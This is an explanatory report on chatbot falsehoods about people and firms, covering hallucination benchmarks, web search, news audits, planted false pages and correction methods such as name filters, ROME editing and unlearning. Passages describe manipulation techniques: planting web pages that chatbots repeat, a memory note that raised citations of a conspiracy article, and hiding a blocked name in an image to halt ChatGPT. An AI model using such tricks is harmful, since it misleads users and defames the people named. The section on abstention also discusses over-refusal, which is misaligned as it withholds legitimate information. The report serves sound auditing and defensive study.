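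Both benchmarks have limited language coverage. *WildHallucinations* took its names only from messages in English, and AA-Omniscience belongs to a set of tests that is mainly in English. Sadeghi and colleagues and the Apertus team found weaker results in other languages, which suggests that English error rates may understate the errors there, but neither test gives an error rate for statements about people or companies in those languages.

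Some firms sell brand monitoring, a service that tracks what chatbots write about a company and its products. These firms may have more data on companies than academic researchers do, but they also gain customers when companies worry about errors. Their error rates are hard to interpret without knowing what they count as an error, since a single figure could combine outdated prices, unflattering comparisons and invented fraud cases. If a firm checks answers only against its client's website, it is partly measuring whether chatbots repeat the client's marketing.

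The choice of companies also matters, because those that pay for monitoring may already have had problems. A commercial interest does not make a result wrong. Artificial Analysis is also a business, but it publishes its formulas and some of its questions, so outsiders can convert and check its rates. A brand-monitoring firm could let outsiders check its results by publishing its prompts, dates, list of companies and full answers.

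### How often users see a damaging falsehood

None of these studies measures how often ordinary users receive a damaging falsehood about a private person. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often users ask about private persons and how often the answers contain such a falsehood. People were among the largest groups in the *WildHallucinations* sample, which shows that users do ask chatbots about other people. But the sample leaves out anyone without a usable web page, including many private persons.

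AI companies are in the best position to measure the rate, because they have the conversations. For the GPT-5.6 report, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last answer in each, and labeled the results automatically. It estimated, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's answers would violate its policy on harassment. It also described the rate of fabricated facts as very low, but warned that its judge model was less precise for this category. The category also isn't limited to facts about people.

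A similar estimate for private persons would be difficult because damaging falsehoods about them are probably rare. If one question in 1,000 is about a private person, and 2 percent of the answers to those questions contain a damaging falsehood, then only 2 of every 100,000 answers overall contain one. OpenAI would have to examine about 150,000 answers to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. A judge model that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless answers would produce about 100 false alarms for every two real cases.

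Human reviewers could identify the false alarms only if they knew the truth about the people named, and a company cannot ask strangers whether they have criminal records just because a user typed their names. A more practical approach would be for the company to publish how often users ask about people who are not public figures, and for volunteers to check answers about themselves, as they did for Staufer and colleagues. Multiplying the rate of such questions by the error rate volunteers find would give only a rough estimate, because volunteers may differ from the people users look up.

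## What web search changes

Most of the error rates in the previous section come from closed-book tests, but many chatbots now search the web before they answer. ChatGPT has browsing switched on by default, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Search lets a model use facts it never learned in training, such as recent news or details about a little-known person. It can also bring in false or irrelevant pages, and a list of sources can make a wrong answer look as if someone has checked it.

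### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Jane Doe, the invented architect from earlier, who gave evidence as an expert witness in a fraud trial. The system goes through five steps, and an error can enter at each one:

| Step | What the system does | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Turns the question into one or more searches | It searches for "Jane Doe fraud" and leaves out her profession |
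| Pages | Picks pages from the results | A page is false, out of date or about another Jane Doe |
| Passages | Reads excerpts or whole pages | The excerpt mentions the trial but ends before explaining her role |
| Summary | Combines the passages into an answer | The answer adds that a court convicted her |
| Citations | Attaches sources to the answer | The linked judgment names another defendant |

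Users may not know what the system searched for. Google said that AI Overviews sometimes run several related searches in the background and combine the results, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The answer to a question about Doe's buildings could therefore also cover her supposed legal troubles.

A page that was accurate when written can still mislead later. In a test by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Copilot answered that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, although Sweden had joined in 2024. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) traces the error to a 2023 article, which Copilot cited accurately.

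The model may also get only part of a page. Common search tools for AI systems return a title, a web address and a short excerpt, and the model can open the page for more. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, imitated these tools by using the first 40 words of each article as the excerpt. The first 40 words of a court report could easily name Doe without explaining that she was a witness.

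A model can make errors when summarizing an accurate source. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes an answer about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court overturned his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that the police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but the BBC article it cited made clear that they had done so while his appeal was still underway. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

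A citation can be wrong even when the text is accurate. Perplexity attributed a description of Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian to the German news program Tagesschau, but the cited page contained no such description. In another case, Perplexity concluded that Elon Musk had not made a Nazi salute because it found no coverage of the incident on a Georgian broadcaster's site. In an entity audit, the same mistake could lead a model to deny that a real lawsuit exists.

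### The same model with and without search

Zhao and colleagues included four models with web search in their 2024 test. Two of them, Perplexity's Sonar models, were based on Meta's Llama 3 models, which the researchers also tested without search.

| Model | Search | Names it answered about | Claims per answer | Unsupported claims, all names | Unsupported claims, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
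| Llama 3 8B | No | 91% | 27 | 21% | 33% |
| Sonar-Small | Yes | 98% | 45 | 16% | 23% |
| Llama 3 70B | No | 88% | 30 | 13% | 19% |
| Sonar-Large | Yes | 98% | 41 | 15% | 22% |

With search, the small model had a lower share of unsupported claims than without it, but the large model had a higher share. Both models wrote longer answers and abstained less with search. Multiplying the share of unsupported claims by the number of claims gives a rough count per answer, which rises with search from about 6 to 7 for the small model and from about 4 to 6 for the large one.

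Perplexity may have changed the Llama models in other ways, so Zhao and colleagues also switched search off in all four models that used it. With search on, three of them gave more answers in which every claim had support, but Sonar-Large gave fewer. Models with search also lost less accuracy on rare names. The test may understate the benefit, because the researchers checked claims against at most ten pages from Google, and Perplexity may have used other pages.

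OpenAI tested gpt-5-thinking and the older o3 with browsing on and off, using prompts that included requests for biographies of notable people. In both settings, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, so search cannot explain the improvement with browsing off.

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, shows the effect of search more directly. Without the web, gpt-5-thinking answered 55 percent of the questions correctly and 40 percent wrongly. With web search it answered 95.1 percent correctly, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, so it got at most 4.9 percent wrong. The two results come from separate tests whose setups may differ, but that is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

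The HalluHard benchmark contains 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Web search lowered the hallucination rate from about 60 to 30 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 53.8 to 38.2 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The researchers also checked separately whether each cited source existed and whether it supported the content. On the research questions, search cut Claude's rate of wrong references from 38.6 to 7 percent and of unsupported content from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search got only 6.4 percent of references wrong, but 51.6 percent of its content still lacked support, so a working link is weak evidence that the sentence next to it is accurate.

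### Why the gain varies so much

Part of the difference comes from the length of the answer. A SimpleQA question has one short answer, which a search can often find. A biography contains dozens of claims, and the model has to find support for each one or leave it out. The 2024 test also used older models and search tools.

Another part depends on how often the search succeeds. Let q be the share of questions for which it finds a page with the answer, e₁ the error rate when it does, and e₀ the error rate when it does not:

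error rate = q × e₁ + (1 − q) × e₀

Suppose the model is wrong 3 percent of the time when it has the right page and 50 percent of the time otherwise. If the search finds that page for 95 percent of questions about a celebrity, the error rate is about 5 percent. If it finds the page for only 30 percent of questions about a private person, the error rate is about 36 percent. Everyone in the test by Zhao and colleagues had at least one usable web page, so their results don't show what happens when a search finds nothing about the right person.

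Search can also make a model less likely to abstain. EBU quotes NewsGuard's observation that chatbots stopped declining questions as they adopted web search. Their non-response rate fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. If a search finds only a page about a namesake, a model without search that answers "I don't know" may be safer for the person being asked about than a model that answers from that page.

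### Audits of answers about the news

The largest journalist-led audit of deployed chatbots is the 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions that came from audiences. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

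| Problem | Share of answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The widely repeated figure of 45 percent is therefore not the share of answers with false statements. The accuracy figure, which was 18 to 22 percent for all four products, comes closer. Sourcing varied far more, with significant issues in 72 percent of Gemini's answers and no more than 24 percent of any other product's. Part of this gap may come from the test itself, because the questions told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster without linking to it.

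Excluding sourcing issues, 14 percent of answers to "Where is Elon Musk from?" had a significant issue, compared with 40 percent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which calls for judgment as well as facts. Several answers were out of date. ChatGPT named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office, and three chatbots named Pope Francis as the current pope after his death, although one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer.

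The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 percent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the drop in significant issues is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the drop in accuracy issues could be. The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026) and does not seem to have repeated the full study.

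For Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026, each about a BBC story published the same day. Of the 12,600 answers, 1,497 were wrong, or about 12 percent. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 95.6 percent of the time. Accuracy averaged 79.3 percent on stories from the BBC's Hindi service and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent on those from the other five regional services.

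The researchers also sorted the errors by cause. In 38.8 percent of them, the system failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7 percent, it found a related source with different facts and answered from that. For example, one question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and it answered 10 percent. When a system found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer. Answering from the wrong source could harm a person if the search misses an article about them and returns one about someone with the same name.

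These figures probably overstate accuracy in ordinary use, because choosing from five options is easier than writing an answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), the paper behind the audit, reports that accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in a one-day check without options. If that drop applied to every day, the average error rate would be about 28 percent instead of 12.

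Accuracy fell even further when the question contained a small false detail. Four leading models scored 88 to 96 percent on ordinary questions but 19 to 70 percent on altered ones. Noticing the falsehood did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80 percent of the false premises and answered 55 percent of the questions correctly, while Grok 4 flagged 59 percent and answered 70 percent correctly, often because its search found the right facts anyway. This part used only 100 questions per model, all in English, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

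Chatbots did better in a test of false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 such stories to six chatbots with web access. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely to fail completely than conventional search engines. NPR counted a search as a complete failure when the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood.

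The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed completely more often than the ordinary links. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of theirs. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers counted as failures contained useful context. The second objection affects how an auditor should grade answers. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caveat only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. That rule also makes sense for an entity audit, because a reader may stop before reaching the caveat.

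Results also depend on which falsehoods the auditor chooses. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several models repeated false claims circulating online about wars, the royal family and other subjects. Some did so even after Full Fact had published its fact checks. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. No chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions about civic life, but some presented outdated information as current, and answers to the same question sometimes changed over time.

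### Election candidates

Auditors have measured little about how chatbots answer questions about individual candidates, and some products have avoided election questions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) found that Gemini answered only 2 percent of prompts about elections. ChatGPT answered most of them but made some errors, such as stating that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory. To test answers about candidates, auditors could use questions that fact-checkers have already answered. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* took this approach with 100 questions about the 2024 British general election.

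Hagar measured which sources models cite when answering questions about an election, not whether their answers are right. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, one of them about the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. A search tool returned a fixed set of ten articles for each question. One article in each set contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. In the El-Sayed set, that article falsely attributed views on the September 11 attacks to him.

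OpenAI's three models never cited the false articles. With no stored information about the user, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a false article in 24 percent of its answers, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 26 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 in 6 percent. Hagar then added a note to the model's memory that the user distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. This raised the figure for Opus 5.5 to 54 percent. A model may cite an article to reject it, so these are not rates of false answers. But they show that two people who ask the same question about a candidate can get different sources because of what the system has stored about them.

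### How often citations support AI Overviews

A reader who checks one cited page may assume that the rest of the summary is equally sound. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, tested this on a large scale by running 55,393 trending searches in the United States in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them. A judge model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages:

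| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, at least in general terms | 89.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Not found on any cited page | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0 percent of claims that Xu and colleagues call unsupported. Overviews contained about 13 claims on average, so between one and two of them were unsupported. One overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, although a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would only loop around it.

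The share of claims not found may be too high, because the researchers did not collect pages from social media, and Facebook, Instagram and YouTube alone supplied about 13 percent of the citations. The judge seems reliable. It agreed with human reviewers on 98 of 100 sampled claims, and both times it was wrong, it was too lenient in marking a claim as supported. But the test measures only whether a summary matches its sources, so an overview that accurately repeats a false accusation would count as supported. Most of the searches were about sports and entertainment, so the results may not hold for private people.

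*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of medical questions, found 24,060 statements in Google's AI Overviews but could score only 12,175 of them against a cited page. The others either had no citation or had at least one cited page that was unavailable and no support in the pages that could be read. An auditor who reports only the share of scorable statements with support would hide that almost half of all the statements could not be checked this way. In one case, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake, although none of the cited pages contained that advice.

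### What happens after someone publishes a false page

Several people have planted a falsehood online to test whether chatbots would repeat it. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He reported that Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated the claim less than 24 hours later, and that Claude did not. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes his account in *Poisoning AI Training Data*. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the BBC also reported similar tactics in information about medical supplements and retirement finances.

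The marketing software firm Ahrefs got a similar result when it invented a maker of luxury paperweights called Xarumei and published conflicting stories about it. In Ahrefs' *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode favored a false article over the company's official answers to common questions, and repeated the article's false founder and location. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that the test covered eight platforms and 56 questions, and cites a critic who thought Ahrefs had misjudged what its findings meant. The test is limited because an invented company lacks the registry entries, customers and press coverage that a real firm has, so the chatbots had little basis for favoring the official page.

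False pages can also affect what chatbots write about a very large company. In *The AI Slop Loop*, lilyraynyc published a false report that Google had changed its search rankings in January 2026. Google's AI Overview said the change had happened, although no other site had reported it. ChatGPT also repeated the report but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements.

In all three tests, the models found few or no accurate pages to set against the false one. In Hagar's experiment, where each false article appeared beside nine others, half of the models never cited it. A working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, described by NPR, also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Private people and small firms may therefore be more exposed than celebrities, because one hostile page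 can make up most of what a search finds about them. None of these tests measured that difference directly, and each covered too few false stories to give a general rate.

### What an auditor should record

To trace a false statement to its source, an auditor should add to the usual log of an answer the search queries, the list of results and the passages that the model received, if the product shows them, and link each claim to its citation. The auditor should also save the full text of every cited page on the same day, because pages change or disappear. For instance, the false report about Google's rankings is no longer online because its author deleted it.

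Running the same search by hand later is not a reliable way to find the sources a model used. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8 percent of the websites cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

With the saved pages, the auditor can sort each false claim:

| What the cited page contains | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The same false claim about the right person | Source error |
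| A claim that used to be true | Outdated source |
| A true claim about a namesake | Wrong page chosen, or two people merged |
| Information that contradicts the claim | Model error |
| Nothing about the claim | Model error, or a page that the model read but did not cite |
| Nothing, because the page is unavailable | Cannot tell |

A model could take an accusation from a page it doesn't cite and cite a harmless page instead. In Hagar's experiment, every model received ten search results, but OpenAI's models cited only about three on average, compared with about seven for Claude.

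Two further tests can narrow down the cause. The auditor can ask the question again with search switched off. If the accusation still appears, the model can produce it from its weights, although a page may also have contributed to the original answer. The auditor can also give the model the saved pages through a fixed search tool, as Hagar did, and then remove one page at a time. If the accusation disappears only when a particular page is missing, that page probably caused it. If it appears even though every page is accurate and about the right person, the model introduced the error. The auditor needs to run each version of these tests several times.

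Hagar's software, TRACE, keeps search results constant and logs everything the model receives, but it does not reproduce any company's product. It can show that a model is capable of an error, but not that the same error occurred in Copilot or an AI Overview. The company behind a commercial product may be the only one with the complete record. That record could matter in disputes such as those involving the solar company Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers, covered later. An affected person should ask the company to preserve it before the answer changes.

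## Ways to correct a false statement, and how well they hold

A company can correct a false statement at several points, from the web page a chatbot reads to the model's weights. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Bellemans, Liao and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder than correcting a customer database. If a model invents a fact about someone, there is no stored record to change, and suppressing one false answer does not stop the model from producing a similar one later. The options also depend on whether an organization controls the training data, the weights or only the prompts.

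| Correction | What changes | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix or remove the web source | A page, or its place in search results | The publisher or the search engine |
| Block a name or phrase | A filter around the model | The company that runs the product |
| Add an instruction or a fact | The text the model receives with the question | The company that runs the product, or a developer building on the model |
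| Edit the weights | The numbers behind one or more facts | Anyone who holds the weights |
| Unlearning | The influence of chosen training text | Anyone who holds the weights, and sometimes the training text too |
| Train the model to abstain | How it responds to unfamiliar names | Anyone who can train it |
| Withdraw the product | Access to the model | The company, except for copies that others have downloaded |

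### Fixing the web source

If a chatbot took a false statement from a web page, the publisher can correct or delete the page. One correction can help every product that searches the web, once each has picked up the new version. But a model that learned the statement in training can still repeat it when it answers without searching. There is also nothing to correct if the page was accurate, as Martin Bernklau's court reports were.

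If the publisher refuses, people in Europe can ask a search engine to stop listing the page in results for their name. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) reports that Google received an average of 47,000 such requests a month, 84 percent of them from private individuals. Nearly half of the requests concerned subjects such as professional life or wrongdoing, and Google approved between 3 and 34 percent of these. It approved 48 to 97 percent of requests in more sensitive categories, such as home addresses and sexual orientation. The page stays online, so a chatbot that uses another search engine may still find it.

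### Blocking a name or phrase

An output filter is quick to add and requires no training. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT displayed an error message and ended the chat whenever the name "David Mayer" came up, whatever they had asked. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

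The site had first noticed the block on Hood's name in mid-2023. A few months earlier, OpenAI had settled his threatened lawsuit by agreeing to filter out the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. But the filter also prevented the chatbot from explaining that Hood was the whistleblower in the case.

OpenAI did not explain most of the blocks. Ars Technica thought complaints about false answers were the likely reason, which fits the cases of Hood and Turley. But Turley said OpenAI had never contacted him, and ChatGPT could still discuss Mark Walters, who had sued the company. OpenAI called the block on David Mayer a mistake by one of its tools and removed it. A spokesperson quoted by the Deccan Herald said only that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy".

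A name filter also affects everyone else with the same name. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The blocks could also help attackers. Riley Goodside, then at the AI company Scale AI, hid the name in faint type in an image of a math problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could include a blocked name in its text to stop ChatGPT from reading the page. Developers who used OpenAI's models through the programming interface could still get answers about all the blocked people.

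A filter for a phrase blocks fewer answers than a filter for a name alone, but a reworded false statement can more easily get past it. If it blocks answers that contain both "John Roe" and "fraud", it will let through "John Roe swindled his clients" and block "a court cleared John Roe of fraud".

OpenAI now has a filter that can block a particular detail about a public figure while leaving accurate details available, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which investigated ChatGPT with three provincial regulators. In an earlier dispute described by The Decoder, OpenAI refused to correct a public figure's data, saying it could not do so without affecting all the information about that person. The filter removes the false detail but does not supply the correct one.

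### Adding a fact or an instruction

A company can also change what the model receives with a question, without changing the weights. For example, it could add a note that John Roe was a witness in a fraud trial, not the defendant. The company then has to check the fact, keep it up to date and decide which questions are about this John Roe. A prepared correction can also tell readers about an accusation they had never heard, as Copilot's answer clearing Bernklau did.

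OpenAI uses web search in a similar way. After someone requests a correction, it can prompt ChatGPT to search for current public information whenever a user asks about that person. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that this effectively deals with the risk of inaccurate answers. The federal regulator accepted these searches, together with OpenAI's other safeguards, as an adequate way to correct inaccurate answers.

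In OpenAI's test with biographies of notable people, search lowered gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate from 3.7 to 1.0 percent. It may help less with private people, since the best page about them may be false or be about someone else with the same name. A person who asks for this correction therefore has good reason to check what a search for their name returns, and perhaps to publish an accurate page.

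### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a few of a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to a factual question. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced one well-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in 2022. ROME treats part of a middle layer of the model as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, called the key, represents a person's name. Multiplying k by a matrix of weights W gives another list, called the value, which carries information about the person.

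Suppose a model wrongly states that John Roe, an invented accountant, works for Alder Bank. He actually works for Birch Bank. ROME first finds the key for his name, k\*. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model complete "John Roe works for" with "Birch Bank". Finally, it changes the weights:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)uᵀ / (uᵀk\*)

Here u is a version of k\* adjusted so that the edit changes the values for other keys as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the name now leads to the new value. For any other key k, the value moves by (v\* − Wk\*) times the ratio uᵀk / uᵀk\*. If the ratio is zero, nothing changes, but if it is 0.3, the value moves by 30 percent of the full correction. An edit can therefore also change the values for names with similar keys. If another man is called John Roe and the question gives only the name, the key is the same, so the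 edit changes the answer about him too.

Researchers usually test an edit in three ways. The model should give the new answer to the original question, give it to paraphrases as well, and leave unrelated facts alone. An edit can pass all three tests and still leave other statements about the person wrong. Suppose Alder Bank is in London and has paid a fine for money laundering, while Birch Bank is in Leeds and has not. After the edit, the answers might look like this:

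| Question | Answer after the edit | Right? |
|---|---|---|
| Where does John Roe work? | Birch Bank | Yes |
| Which company employs John Roe? | Birch Bank | Yes |
| Where does Mary Poe work? | Cedar Insurance, as before | Yes |
| In which city does John Roe work? | London | No, Leeds |
| Did John Roe's employer pay a fine for money laundering? | Yes | No |
| Which accountants work for Alder Bank? | John Roe and others | No |

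The first three rows are the usual tests. The city and the fine can stay wrong because the model may have learned to associate them with Roe's name separately, rather than deriving them from his employer. The last question starts from the bank's name, which has a different key. Researchers call such changes to related facts ripple effects. They can matter more to the person concerned than the edited fact, since here the link to money laundering remains after the correction.

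Edits can also fade when a company trains the model further. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) tested this by editing three older models, GPT-J, GPT2-XL and Llama 2, and then training them on unrelated commonsense questions. Fewer edits worked afterward in all but four combinations of model, editing method and training method. With several editing methods, further training also removed a larger share of the edits when there were more of them, which would be a problem for a company that receives thousands of correction requests.

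However, when the researchers edited 1,000 facts in GPT2-XL with MEMIT, an extension of ROME for many facts at once, further training of all the weights raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. Some edits that had failed at first began to work. Today's commercial models are much larger and newer than the ones tested, so their exact losses may differ. Still, a company cannot assume that an edit will survive an update. A newly trained model will not contain the edit unless the company makes it again.

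### Unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training text, called the forget set, while preserving everything else. The only exact way is to train the model again from the start without that text, which takes a great deal of computation for a large model. Methods that need less computation train the existing model to make the unwanted text less likely, or weaken the parts of the network that help recall it, but there is no proof that the information is gone.

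Staufer notes that researchers have often recovered supposedly forgotten information, either by training the model a little more or by using prompts designed to get around its restrictions. Few people asking about a neighbor would do this, but ordinary model updates also involve further training, so the information could return without anyone trying to recover it. Related facts are so intertwined in a model that it is difficult to confirm that one is gone.

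False statements about people pose a more basic obstacle to unlearning. If a model invented a conviction, no training text contains it, so it is unclear what belongs in the forget set. Removing Bernklau's court reports would have meant deleting accurate articles, and might have left the model with even less information about who he was. Magnussen and Böhme consider errors of fact or location and outdated information relatively easy to unlearn, because someone can identify what to remove. They expect more difficulty with errors of role, relation, context, identity and inference. Unlearning also removes information without replacing it, so a model that gave a false biography of someone may then have none to give.

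OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it cannot remove a person's data from a trained model, because the influence of each piece of text is spread across billions of weights. Instead, it blocks the information in answers and filters it out of future training. It has also developed a tool that masks names, telephone numbers and other personal details in training text, which should reduce the false or private details that new models learn. But a model with no information about someone can still guess, so masking works best if the model also learns to abstain.

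### Finding what to correct with WikiMem

Before anyone can edit a fact about a person or make a model unlearn it, they need to know what the model associates with that person. Staufer built WikiMem to find this out. It covers 243 kinds of personal facts from the public database Wikidata, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions, with sentence templates and 100 alternative answers for each kind.

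WikiMem does not ask the model a question. It measures how improbable the model finds sentences such as "Jane Doe's occupation is architect" and "Jane Doe's occupation is nurse". A lower number means a more probable sentence. Common occupations would usually win this comparison, so WikiMem adjusts the result:

score = (generic person − named person) − (generic person − similar names)

The generic person is a phrase such as "this person", and the similar names are scrambled versions such as "Enaj Doe". With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

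| Occupation | Generic person | Jane Doe | Similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| Nurse | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |

The model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about a nurse, because 4.5 is lower than 6.0. But her name makes "architect" much more likely than it would be for other people, so "architect" gets the higher score. If a true answer ranks above all the alternatives, WikiMem counts the fact as memorized. A separate measure of strength shows how far the true answer is ahead of the next one.

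Staufer tested 15 openly available models on five basic facts about 200 people, half of them well known and half less so, using 11 phrasings for each fact. When a fact counted as memorized only if the right answer came first in every phrasing, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8 percent of the facts about well-known people and 22.4 percent of those about the others. When one phrasing was enough, the figure for well-known people rose above 80 percent. A model that fails to produce a fact in one test can therefore still produce it when someone rephrases the question.

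These tests were for finding true facts, but an auditor could add a false accusation to the list of possible answers and see where it ranks. Some answer always comes first, even for a person with no convictions, so the auditor should compare the top answer's lead with the leads for invented names. A high score also does not prove that the model would write the accusation in an ordinary answer, so the auditor should check with normal questions before asking for a correction.

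WikiMem has other limits. The test was only in English and excluded commercial chatbots, which often don't expose the probabilities it needs. It covered only people with Wikidata entries, which leaves out most private people. Adding true facts about a person to the sentence lowered the memorization rates in every model, perhaps because it made more continuations plausible. An auditor who adds such facts to distinguish people with the same name could therefore miss an association that would appear with the name alone.

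### Training the model to abstain

A company can train a model to decline questions about people on whom it has little information. Magnussen and Böhme suggest having it refuse questions about anyone who is not famous. This could prevent false statements that the people concerned would never discover, whereas most other corrections begin with a complaint.

A model that declines to answer questions about little-known people also withholds true information about them. An architect who depends on people finding her work may prefer a few errors to an answer that she is unknown. Training can also make a model refuse far more than it should, as happened in the Apertus project. Models can also make errors about people whose names are familiar to them. The model that misstated Bernklau's role had probably seen his name often.

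A model trained to withhold private information can still make false statements about people, so companies need to test for those separately. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 not to reveal private information such as home addresses, and that this had worked 98 and 100 percent of the time in its own tests. But it had no measure of how often the models disclosed opinions or rumors about people, and the regulators found several examples of false statements about private individuals.

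### Withdrawing a product: Google's Gemma

Withdrawing a model is the broadest correction, and Google partly withdrew Gemma after it falsely linked US Senator Marsha Blackburn to criminal allegations. According to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), when Gemma was asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, it responded with links to fake news articles. Blackburn wrote to Google, which then removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported that developers could still use Gemma through the programming interface and that Google had not intended it for factual questions from consumers.

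The withdrawal stopped people from asking Gemma about Blackburn on one website, but it did not change the model. In a second letter, on November 21, 2025, Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of other applications. Google cannot recall copies that run on other people's computers. It could release a corrected version, but each developer would decide whether to install it. The withdrawal also took Gemma away from AI Studio users who had never asked about a politician.

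Blackburn wrote that Google's main chatbot, Gemini, did not invent allegations when someone asked it the same question, and concluded that Google could have prevented the error in Gemma. Her example does not show why Gemini gave a better answer. Gemini may be a larger model, use web search or have a filter that Gemma lacks, and she does not say in her letter how many times anyone asked the question. She quoted Google as calling such errors "hallucinations" inherent to all language models. Even if that is right, some products could make them less often than others.

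### Asking a company for a correction

OpenAI accepts removal requests through its privacy portal from people with or without a ChatGPT account. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for proof of identity, links to the chats that contain the information, and precise reasons for removing it. A representative can apply on someone's behalf. OpenAI then weighs the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, considering factors such as their role in public life, the sensitivity of the information and its effect on them.

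OpenAI judges accuracy from the evidence in the request and cannot independently investigate disputed facts, so the person making the request may have to prove that something never happened. A court decision or a certificate from the criminal records office would help, though neither is likely to settle a vague accusation of misconduct. People who learn of an accusation from someone else, as Ashley MacIsaac did, may have no chat to link to. They can ask for a saved copy, or repeat the question themselves and share that conversation. The form covers personal data, so it is of little use to a company.

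If OpenAI confirms the error, it may try to correct it by training the model further. If that fails, it adds details such as the person's name to a blocklist, and filters look for them in questions and answers. Someone asking for a correction should therefore say whether they would accept a complete block on their name. People with common names may get no help, because OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information is about the person making the request. It gave the Canadian regulators no figures on how often it can verify this.

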